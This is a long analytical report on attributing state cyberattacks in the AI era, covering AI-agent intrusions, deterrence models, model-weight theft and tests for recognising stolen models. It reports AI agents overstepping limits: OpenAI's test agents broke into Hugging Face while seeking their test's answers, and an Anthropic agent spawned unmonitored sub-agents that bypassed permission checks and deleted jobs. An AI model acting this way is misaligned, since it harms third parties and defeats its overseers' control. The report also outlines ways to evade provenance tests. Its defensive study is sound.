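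Provider records can also point to an innocent customer. A program identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters tied to the account that pays, and thieves collect keys that programmers carelessly leave in published code. The French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month and switched between them, so his requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. The owner of a stolen key is in the same position as Karen in Lin's scenario, whose computer relayed an attack without her knowledge. Other attackers reach a model through a reseller, whose account may be the only one the provider can see.

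### Taiwan and the unidentified model

Over four days in July 2026, up to eight AI agents working together mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the Israeli company Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Dream published its findings on 12 August.

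Neither Dream nor the Taiwanese government named a culprit. In *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, Liu quotes Taiwan's digital ministry as finding "clear indications that the attacks originated overseas". Experts told Liu that a Chinese link was highly probable because internal documents from the operation were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional characters. The experts left open whether the instigator was "public or private", so they stopped short of blaming the Chinese government.

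The targets, which included a nuclear safety agency and energy companies, fit that suspicion. The use of simplified Chinese is weaker evidence than it would be if a person had written the text. Agents usually write in the language of their instructions, but an operator who wanted to frame China could tell them to use simplified Chinese.

It is also unclear whether any AI company has records of the attack. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, according to *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026). CyberScoop describes the models as open-source, but the two components it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks. A framework passes tasks to a model, which may be hosted by a company or open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights so that anyone can run it. If the attackers used a hosted model, a company may have a log of the whole operation without knowing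 what it is, but no provider would have records if they ran a copy on their own machines.

### TeamT5 and the exposed files

Later in August, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 said groups affiliated with the Chinese government were using DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group, Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email with a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek.

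TeamT5 based this on scripts and logs it had obtained. The article does not explain how TeamT5 linked this material to the three groups, or the groups to the state. If it recognised the groups from earlier work, their use of AI had not hidden them. TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, but other causes, including better detection, could account for part of that increase.

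A provider may have records even when a hacker uses an open-weight model, because many users pay the developer to run the model for them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek may therefore have had his instructions, though a foreign investigator would be unlikely to get them.

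The hacker's agent exposed him, so Unit 42 did not need DeepSeek's help. In response to a message from him, the agent started a file server in his home directory, which put his target lists, passwords for AI services, command history and session logs on the open internet. He had been careful elsewhere, deleting files and turning off some logging, and Unit 42 concluded that manual work would not have left these traces. Unit 42 used his activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to place him in Zhuhai, in southern China. It described him as an opportunist and did not link him to the government. OpenAI separately confirmed that it had already disabled an account it believed was his.

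Such files can also help analysts group intrusions. Trend Micro had access to leaked conversations between a group and the AI agent it used against six Mexican government bodies. The details matched a news report about an unnamed group, and indicators in a later report confirmed that the two groups were the same.

These discoveries cover only careless AI operations, because Dream, Unit 42 and Trend Micro all depended on files that the attackers had failed to protect. An intelligence service that ran its model on its own machines and kept the logs private would leave investigators only what the victim could see.

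### Hugging Face: 17,000 events and no culprit

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, shows how little a victim may learn about who controls an agent. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, had reconstructed the timeline and knew which passwords the agents had touched. It thought the system was built on a tool for security research, but did not know which model was involved or whether that model was hosted or open-weight. It reported the intrusion to the police without naming a suspect.

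Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then wrote that the company had suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). But he said this only after OpenAI's announcement, and a criminal or a spy could have used an equally capable model. What the intruder looked for was a better clue. Thomas Wolf, the company's chief scientist, said that it had browsed cybersecurity datasets and had not looked for anything a human thief could sell (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). In hindsight this fits, because the models were looking for the answers to their test.

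OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week afterwards. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the effects of the attack, still unaware that it was responsible. On 20 July it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords it had found while investigating its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

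The intrusion was attributed only when somebody compared the victim's evidence with the operator's. A victim of espionage could try the same comparison by sending its list of stolen passwords to the large AI companies, but this would work only if the spies had used a hosted model. A government that had run the agents itself would have no reason to come forward as OpenAI did.

### Do attackers or analysts gain more?

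Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that AI makes Chinese operations harder to trace because the companies behind Chinese models do not report misuse as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The cases partly support him, since neither Dream nor TeamT5 could always identify the model, and none of the cases includes a report from a Chinese company like Anthropic's on GTG-1002. Skilled attackers may also choose open-weight models to avoid monitoring, as Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out.

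But provider records are a recent addition to the evidence, and investigators identified APT1 without them. An attacker who avoids them still needs servers, accounts and money, which the FBI used to trace QTFY. The loss of human habits is more serious because analysts have long relied on them as evidence, and it happens whichever country's model the attacker uses.

The number of attacks may affect attribution as much as the evidence each one leaves. If analysts can thoroughly investigate 100 of 200 intrusions and the total doubles to 400, they will investigate a quarter instead of half, unless they also work faster.

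There is some evidence that AI speeds up the investigation of intrusions. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the 17,000 events from its intrusion and estimated that this took hours instead of days. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the GTG-1002 campaign. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and concern working out what the intruder did. Hugging Face's faster analysis did not identify a suspect. The automated attribution tools tested so far relied on people to collect the evidence first. AI could read a suspect's mailbox in minutes, but investigators would still need a court order to seize it.

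Analysts may also be unable to get help from the best models. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

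## Does the risk of being identified restrain states?

The risk of being identified seems to change how states spy more than whether they spy. Some hacking groups have vanished after the United States charged their members, while others have replaced their tools or carried on. Identification hurts a government only if serious consequences follow, and they seldom do after espionage.

### A simple model

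Suppose a government expects a gain G from an intrusion and a penalty L if the victim's government punishes it. The penalty comes only if someone detects the intrusion, the victim's government then works out who did it, and that government then decides to act. If the chances of these steps are d, a and p, the attacker should hold back only if

d × a × p × L > G

With illustrative probabilities of 0.5 for detection, 0.8 for attribution and 0.3 for punishment, the chance that an intrusion is punished is 0.12, so the penalty must exceed about 8.3 times the gain to deter it. If an intrusion would save a state $100 million in research, the penalty would have to exceed about $833 million.

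| Change to the example | Product | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Attribution becomes certain | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Detection becomes certain | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Punishment becomes certain | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Raising any of the three chances by 10% has the same effect, but the chance of attribution has little room to rise and the chance of punishment has a lot. A victim in this position would therefore gain much more from a firm policy of punishment than from better forensics.

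The value of 0.3 may be too high. Of the 82 incidents that the Internet Governance Project examined, governments had named someone in 27%, and an accusation is not always a punishment. The attacker also acts on its own estimates of these chances, which may be wrong. Because official attributions can take years, the officials who ordered an intrusion may have left their posts before any penalty arrives.

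### Valuable targets

The chances in the model depend on the target. Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), argues that attribution is likeliest where the stakes are high. Put simply, a victim will pay for an investigation if

a × V > K

where V is the value of knowing who did it and K is the cost of finding out. An investigation that costs $2 million and has a 40% chance of success is worthwhile only if the answer is worth more than $5 million. A small company will usually give up, while a government that has lost military secrets will keep going. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, summarise Lindsay's conclusion as being that deterrence works for high-value targets and that defence is the wiser investment for the rest.

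If Lindsay is right, the many thefts from ordinary companies are poor evidence of what states would risk against a more valuable target. But the attacker also gains more from a more valuable target, and a state will work harder to hide when it wants something badly. High stakes don't guarantee punishment either. The United States, for example, never formally accused China of stealing its personnel records.

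### When an accusation pays

Edwards and colleagues model the victim's decision to accuse. They call an attacker "vulnerable" if an accusation would hurt it, for instance because it is in a weak diplomatic position. Accusing an attacker that is not vulnerable only makes the victim look powerless. A victim that can't tell which kind it faces should accuse if

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here v is the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, C is the victim's loss from an accusation that doesn't hurt the attacker, n is its loss from saying nothing, and g is its gain from an accusation that does hurt the attacker. If C is 6, g is 4 and n is 2, the victim should accuse when v is above 0.4. If public anger raises n to 5, the threshold falls to 0.1. Edwards and colleagues explain the American accusation against Russia in October 2016 in roughly this way. Pressure to say something had grown, although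 President Obama doubted that "public shaming" would have much effect on Russia.

In this model, an attacker that is vulnerable to blame and expects to be accused should attack only if its gain exceeds the harm from the accusation. An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack, however good the victim's evidence is. Better attribution is therefore rarely worth much to the victim, which does better to make the theft less rewarding or the accusation more painful. The exception is when two states could each attack the other and blame would hurt both, because better attribution on both sides then makes peace more stable.

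The model leaves out private complaints, such as those the United States made to China in 2015 over the personnel records. In the model, a victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable always accuses the attacker publicly.

### How better evidence can backfire

Real victims usually have several suspects. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, show that this links the suspects' decisions even if they never communicate. In their model, a state attacks if

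G ÷ L > P₁ − P₀

where P₁ is its chance of punishment if it attacks and P₀ is its chance of punishment over a false alarm, when nobody has attacked. If P₁ is 0.12 and P₀ is 0.04, the penalty has to exceed 12.5 times the gain instead of 8.3. A state that expects blame anyway has less to lose by attacking.

One of their hypothetical examples has Iran as the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the suspects. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects leave the same trace, as do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. The other half leave a trace unique to Saudi Arabia. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. When Iran finds the shared trace, the probability that Israel attacked is therefore 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

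Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these leave the trace that had been uniquely Saudi. The consequences follow in steps:

1. The formerly Saudi trace now means Saudi Arabia with a probability of only 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after it.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the shared traces are now Saudi, so the probability that one means Israel drops to 62%.
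4. Iran stops retaliating after those too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

Iran detects more attacks than before but does not deter any. Saudi Arabia became bolder, and because an aggressive suspect draws suspicion away from the others, Israel became bolder too.

Better evidence can make attacks more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Koreans use, but find it in only some North Korean attacks. When they don't find it, they become less sure that North Korea was responsible, or that there was an attack at all, so they are less willing to retaliate. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the discovery raises the probability that North Korea attacks from one in four to one in three.

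Other improvements always help, including fewer false alarms and better detection that leaves the culprit as easy to identify as before. In The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three researchers advise governments to retaliate hard when the culprit is clear and hold back when it isn't. They also recommend concentrating on the adversaries easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

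These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the victim's evidence is, but the Russian hackers whom the Dutch reportedly watched in Moscow had no idea what their opponents could see. A victim that improves its evidence in secret can only benefit. The model also assumes that a victim wants to punish any culprit it is sure of. This removes the weakest step in the simple model, so the results probably describe sabotage better than espionage.

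### The fall in Chinese intrusions

The best-known evidence that pressure works is the decline in Chinese intrusions around the time of the agreement against commercial theft that Presidents Obama and Xi reached on 25 September 2015. In June 2016, FireEye published a study of 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Private security executives and government advisers concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to a Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

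Much of the fall came before the promise, though. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The most recent figures are also probably too low. The study came out in June 2016, and the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2015 had gone unnoticed for 146 days. Many victims of intrusions in May 2016 would therefore not yet have known about them. This delay can't explain most of the earlier fall, because there had been 11 months to discover intrusions that were under way in July 2015.

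| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American charges and threats of sanctions | The decline began around the time of the first charges against Chinese officers, in May 2014 | Several other changes came at the same time |
| Xi's reforms of the army | He was centralising hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for themselves | The main reorganisation came only at the end of 2015 |
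| The agreement | Intrusions dropped again before Xi's visit to Washington | They had already been falling for a year |
| Greater stealth | Some groups adopted tools that were harder to detect | FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods |

FireEye credited the decline to a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials saw the figures as proof that their approach had worked, whereas *Attribution by Indictment* calls the cause unclear and early claims of success premature. FireEye's chart combines American victims with those in 25 other countries. Separate monthly figures for each country would help identify the cause, because if intrusions fell as steeply in countries that had made no threats, China's reforms would be the more likely explanation.

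American pressure probably did contribute. *Persistent Enforcement* describes the June 2014 arrest in Canada of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal plans for American aircraft. The arrest received much less publicity than the charges a month earlier against the army officers, who were safe in China, but later reporting suggested that Chinese officials took it more seriously.

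The intrusions that continued did not clearly break the agreement either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software, which could help an army as well as a manufacturer. The agreement did not cover military spying.

The lull had ended by early 2018, when researchers were reporting more Chinese theft of trade secrets. Some thought the Ministry of State Security had taken over the work from the army. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the ministry over a 12-year campaign against companies that run other firms' computer systems. US cabinet members then accused China of breaking the agreement, and 12 allied governments issued their own statements criticising China. If the agreement restrained China at all, it did so for at most about three years.

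### What groups did after exposure

Groups have reacted to exposure and pressure in very different ways.

| Reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Boyusec, a Chinese contractor, disbanded a month after prosecutors announced charges against three of its employees in November 2017 |
| Moved to other victims | One Chinese group stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan |
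| Replaced tools and became stealthier | After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool it relied on, another group switched to new ones, some of them harder to detect |
| Changed nothing | A third group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016 |

FireEye linked only the change of tools to a particular exposure. The group that avoided American victims may have received new orders for reasons unrelated to exposure, and companies in Taiwan did not benefit from its restraint.

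Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded CrowdStrike, said in 2020 that the servers and other infrastructure of three Chinese groups, APT1, APT3 (Boyusec) and APT10, had disappeared after prosecutors charged their members. In CyberScoop's *Accused Chinese hackers abandon techniques after U.S. indictments*, he adds that some of the hackers may have moved to units nobody had yet identified, and that Russian and Iranian hackers tend to "ignore the indictments and move on". When a group's servers disappear, outsiders can't easily tell whether its members have stopped hacking or only replaced the servers.

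Charges seldom lead to arrests. *Persistent Enforcement* counted 24 American cases against 93 people since 2014. Almost all the cases concerned hacking or online influence campaigns for foreign states, and only 6% of the accused had been arrested by 2020. An officer who stays in Russia loses little more than the ability to travel to Western countries. The risk matters most to freelancers and contractors who want to travel or live abroad. Karim Baratov, who hacked email accounts for Russia's FSB from Canada, received a five-year sentence.

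Exposure can also provoke more hacking. When international bodies investigated Russia's doping programme and the Salisbury poisoning, the GRU tried to hack them. Russia cared about its reputation, but tried to protect it by discrediting the investigators.

### After the sanctions

More recent penalties have not visibly stopped Chinese or Russian spying. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions over Chinese hacking, days after the government disclosed an intrusion into the Treasury's network, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The following month, Recorded Future's *RedMike (Salt Typhoon) Exploits Vulnerable Cisco Devices of Global Telecommunications Providers* (2025) reported that Salt Typhoon was still breaking into telephone companies despite American sanctions, and had tried to exploit more than 1,000 network devices since December.

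That was too early to judge the sanctions. The Record dates the group's January scans to the 13th and 23rd, so the penalties were at most a few weeks old. In August 2025, IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an official advisory, described Chinese state hackers keeping long-term access to telephone companies' routers, in activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. In February 2026, an FBI official said the group still posed a broad threat, CyberScoop (2026) reported. Some of that access may predate the sanctions, but the hackers had evidently not given it up.

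Russian groups have also continued hacking. The United States imposed sanctions over SolarWinds in April 2021, and governments have since blamed Russia for attacks on a satellite network in 2022 and Poland's power grid in 2025. In August 2026 Recorded Future reported new attacks on defence and diplomatic targets by BlueDelta, its name for the GRU's APT28. Western countries had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, so a few more over hacking add little.

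### Counting attacks that never happened

None of this shows that penalties had no effect, because nobody can count the intrusions that a state considered and dropped. Investigators see only the attacks that were carried out and detected. Suppose a country suffers 100 intrusions a year and detects half of them. If the number it detects falls from 50 to 25, the attackers may have halved their intrusions. They may just as well have made 100 again but hidden them better, so that the country detected only a quarter.

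A state that has been deterred can also look the same as one that is waiting to attack. Volt Typhoon had access to American water and energy companies for years without causing a blackout. China may have feared retaliation, or it may have been waiting for a crisis, as American agencies believe. Minutes of the meetings where officials chose targets would settle such questions, but spies rarely obtain them and governments rarely publish them.

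### Tolerated, but not free

Many specialists think identification barely restrains espionage. Most governments spy, international law traditionally doesn't forbid it, and victims often prefer to say nothing. Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict* argues that the United States should generally stop charging state hackers and disrupt their operations instead, leaving prosecutors to pursue ordinary criminals. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, adds that a victim must judge what the intruder intended as well as who it was. The same access to a power company could be used for spying or sabotage, and working out which is intended takes more time and evidence.

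Defenders of public accusations reply that small consequences add up. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that criminal charges have led to some arrests and may discourage individual hackers from working with particular states. *Persistent Enforcement* recommends steady use of charges to disrupt hackers' work, without expecting any one case to change a government's mind. Hurel and Mott, in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, want governments to respond faster and proportionately to intrusions that fall short of an armed attack.

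The simple model can include such costs. Let R be the cost of replacing the tools and servers that the victim exposes after it detects an intrusion. The attacker should then hold back if

d × (a × p × L + R) > G

With the same chances as before, a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 6, so the attack goes ahead. If replacing the tools costs 4, the total expected loss rises to 8, which is still less than the gain. If replacing them costs 10, the total is 11, and the attack is no longer worthwhile.

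When a defender publishes a backdoor's code, the backdoor becomes less useful and the attacker may have to replace it, even if nobody learns who wrote it. Part of the deterrent effect credited to attribution therefore comes from detection. States can also reduce the burden of replacing tools. The BRICKSTORM intruders seem to have used separate domains for each victim, so that losing one did not expose the others, and AI models are making new malware easier to write.

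## Would the theft of AI model weights be attributed, and how soon?

If a state stole a frontier model's weights and somebody noticed, a government might publicly name the thief about eight months after the break-in. This estimate comes from thefts of other secrets, because no government or AI developer has publicly reported a state theft of frontier weights. The theft might also go unnoticed and so never be attributed.

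### What has happened so far

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. SecurityWeek points out that a thief can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

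The known incidents are leaks and lesser intrusions. RAND counts one definite and one arguable leak of a leading model, and cites press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak has a known link to a state. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

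In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. They could access Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights.

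### How well developers protect their weights

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, a log of every sensitive interaction |
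| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, automatic searches for unusual activity |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, logs protected by hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

RAND estimates the leading state hackers can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A state that badly wanted a frontier model would probably give the theft top priority, so only security level 5 would offer much protection. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet reach that level. A draft standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

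The higher levels are based on disputed judgements. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

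According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. The company said that no frontier developer could yet stop either group.

Stronger protection could slow developers' work on new models. Rosen said developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

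RAND's security levels describe how well a developer can prevent theft, but some of the measures they include also preserve evidence for attribution. RAND recommends hardware protection for logs only at level 4 and above. At a developer that has reached only level 3, a skilled intruder may be able to delete logs of the intrusion, as Volt Typhoon selectively did at American infrastructure companies.

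### Tracing the break-in

Investigators would probably start with the developer's own records. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outbound traffic, approval by two people and searches for unusual activity. An intruder who needs two people's approval has to deceive or impersonate both, which leaves more traces than using a single stolen password. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic removed caveats about six of the ten from the public version of its report.

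Limits on outbound traffic could help a great deal because frontier models are so large. If a limit held the thief to 10 gigabytes a day, copying two terabytes would take 200 days, longer than the median espionage intruder in Mandiant's figures stays unnoticed. But the thief could first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some accuracy, and finish in 50 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and hinder legitimate work.

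Even a careful developer's records can have gaps. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor these agents, so the company discovered the problem only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying weights removes nothing, so a theft through a similar gap would not be discovered in the same way.

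The thief might also be an employee. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, which would also give investigators a short list of suspects. But an outsider may have stolen an employee's login, and even a guilty employee may have planned to sell the weights to the highest bidder. To show that a state was behind the theft, investigators would need payments or messages linking the thief to that state, as they would for a hacking contractor. Developers are preparing for such cases. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

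Investigators would also ask which states had the ability and motive to steal the weights. Needing the computing power to run a model excludes fewer states than needing enough to train one, because running it takes far less. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Stealing the weights takes more skill than running the model, but it may be getting easier. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how attacks run by AI agents have spread from a suspected state group to every type of attacker the company investigated.

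A short list of suspects makes attribution faster but not necessarily more reliable. Suppose investigators start out 70% confident that one country is responsible because it has the strongest motive. They then find a clue that is twice as likely to appear if that country did it as if it didn't. Their confidence rises to 82%, although the clue is weak. If they had started at 50%, the same clue would have raised it only to 67%. Another state that wanted to frame the obvious suspect would therefore need to plant very little evidence.

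### Recognising a stolen model

If a suspicious model appears later, the developer can test whether it descends from the stolen one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by comparing weights. Each layer of a language model contains many units, which can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers train their models separately, there is no reason for the 17th unit in a layer of one model to resemble the 17th in the same layer of the other. A model made by further training a stolen copy will normally keep the original order, so units in the same position will still resemble each other.

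The test uses this difference as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure the similarity again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. Count how many of the shuffled versions are at least as similar to the other model as the unshuffled version was.

At a significance threshold of 0.001, the test would falsely match only one in 1,000 pairs of separately trained models. Investigators can therefore choose their false-alarm rate by setting the threshold. They still have to count how many tests they run, because comparing a stolen model with 50 unrelated ones at this threshold would give about a 5% chance of at least one false match.

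The rate of missed copies is less certain. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 published models and recognised every related pair. Even if all 210 pairs had been related, this result would still have allowed a miss rate of up to 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Many of the pairs were unrelated, so the true rate could be higher.

A thief can also defeat the simple version of the test by shuffling the units himself, so the researchers developed another version that first works out which units correspond. It performed well in their experiments but lacks the simple version's mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

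A match would show where the model came from, but not who broke in. The country using the model might have bought it from a criminal.

### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute over two Chinese models shows what can happen when a test for copying has no known error rate. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI argued on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely certain weights varied in each layer of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

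Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had complied with the licences of the open-source code it used. Critics of the test said that models with no known connection could also score highly on it. Someone who claimed to have worked on Pangu then posted, also anonymously, an account of copying inside Huawei.

Readers can interpret the 0.927 figure only if they know how often unrelated models of similar design score as high, because it is not the probability that Huawei copied Qwen. The shuffling in Zhu and colleagues' test provides that kind of comparison.

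The two sides did not agree on a finding, even though the conditions for settling the dispute were unusually good. Both companies had published their models' weights, so anyone could repeat the comparison. Alibaba had also made Qwen free to download, so nobody had to prove a break-in.

### When the resemblance has another explanation

Investigators who can only send questions to a suspicious model have to compare its answers with the original's. Similar answers are much weaker evidence of theft, because distillation also makes models answer alike. A company accused of stealing weights could say it had only trained on the other model's outputs, or on text from the internet that contained them.

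Distillation would often be a believable explanation for a model's resemblance to Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages and answers with Claude between May and July. Some developers bought other people's conversations with American models from resellers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot also fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies. A Chinese model that sounds like Claude is therefore weak evidence that anybody stole Claude's weights.

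Comparing the two models' weights can distinguish theft from distillation. A company that distils a model trains its own weights, and the guarantee in Zhu and colleagues' test holds whatever text the two models learned from. But investigators would need the suspect's weights, which a thief would have good reason to keep private.

A developer can secretly train its model to give a strange answer to a strange prompt, then test a suspected copy just by sending it that prompt. If the answer is the same, ordinary distillation is an unlikely explanation, because someone distilling the model probably would not have used that prompt. A thief might remove the behavior by training the model further.

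A state could avoid all these tests by using the stolen model only inside its own agencies, for example to write malware or analyse intercepted messages, where no outsider could question it. It could also distil the stolen model into a new one and release only that. The new model's weights would not match the stolen ones, and its answers would look like the result of ordinary distillation.

### The nearest precedent

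The closest official attribution so far to one for weight theft concerns distillation. In a joint advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies often used proxy services that hid their identities.

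The agencies stated the companies' role as fact but the government's awareness of it only as likely. Awareness is also a much weaker link than an order or a payment. Under the legal rules Chen and colleagues describe, it would not make China responsible for what the companies did.

Some of the dates in the accusation are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The mistake does not refute the accusation, though the accused companies could use it to dispute the agencies' account.

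The advisory also shows that officials can act fairly quickly. It accuses Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only three months before the advisory came out, though the earliest distillation it describes took place nearly two years before.

A theft of weights would be harder to attribute that quickly, for several reasons.

| | Distillation | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
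| What the copier gets | Answers for training its own model | The model itself |
| How it gets access | Customer accounts, often under false names | A break-in or an insider |
| Evidence | Requests, accounts and payments that the developer can record | Whatever the thief failed to delete |
| Product that outsiders can examine | Usually a public model | Possibly none |
| What the developer can do once it notices | Close the accounts or alter the answers | Nothing, if the copy is complete |

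The last difference matters most. The agencies advised developers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the distillers gain less from them, but a developer can't change a copy of the weights already on someone else's computers.

### Eight months, or 2.2 doublings

In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, espionage intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days. If a theft of model weights went undetected for that long and a government then took four months to name the state responsible, official attribution would come about eight months after the intrusion began. Four months is an optimistic assumption, since the median in the famous espionage cases was about eight.

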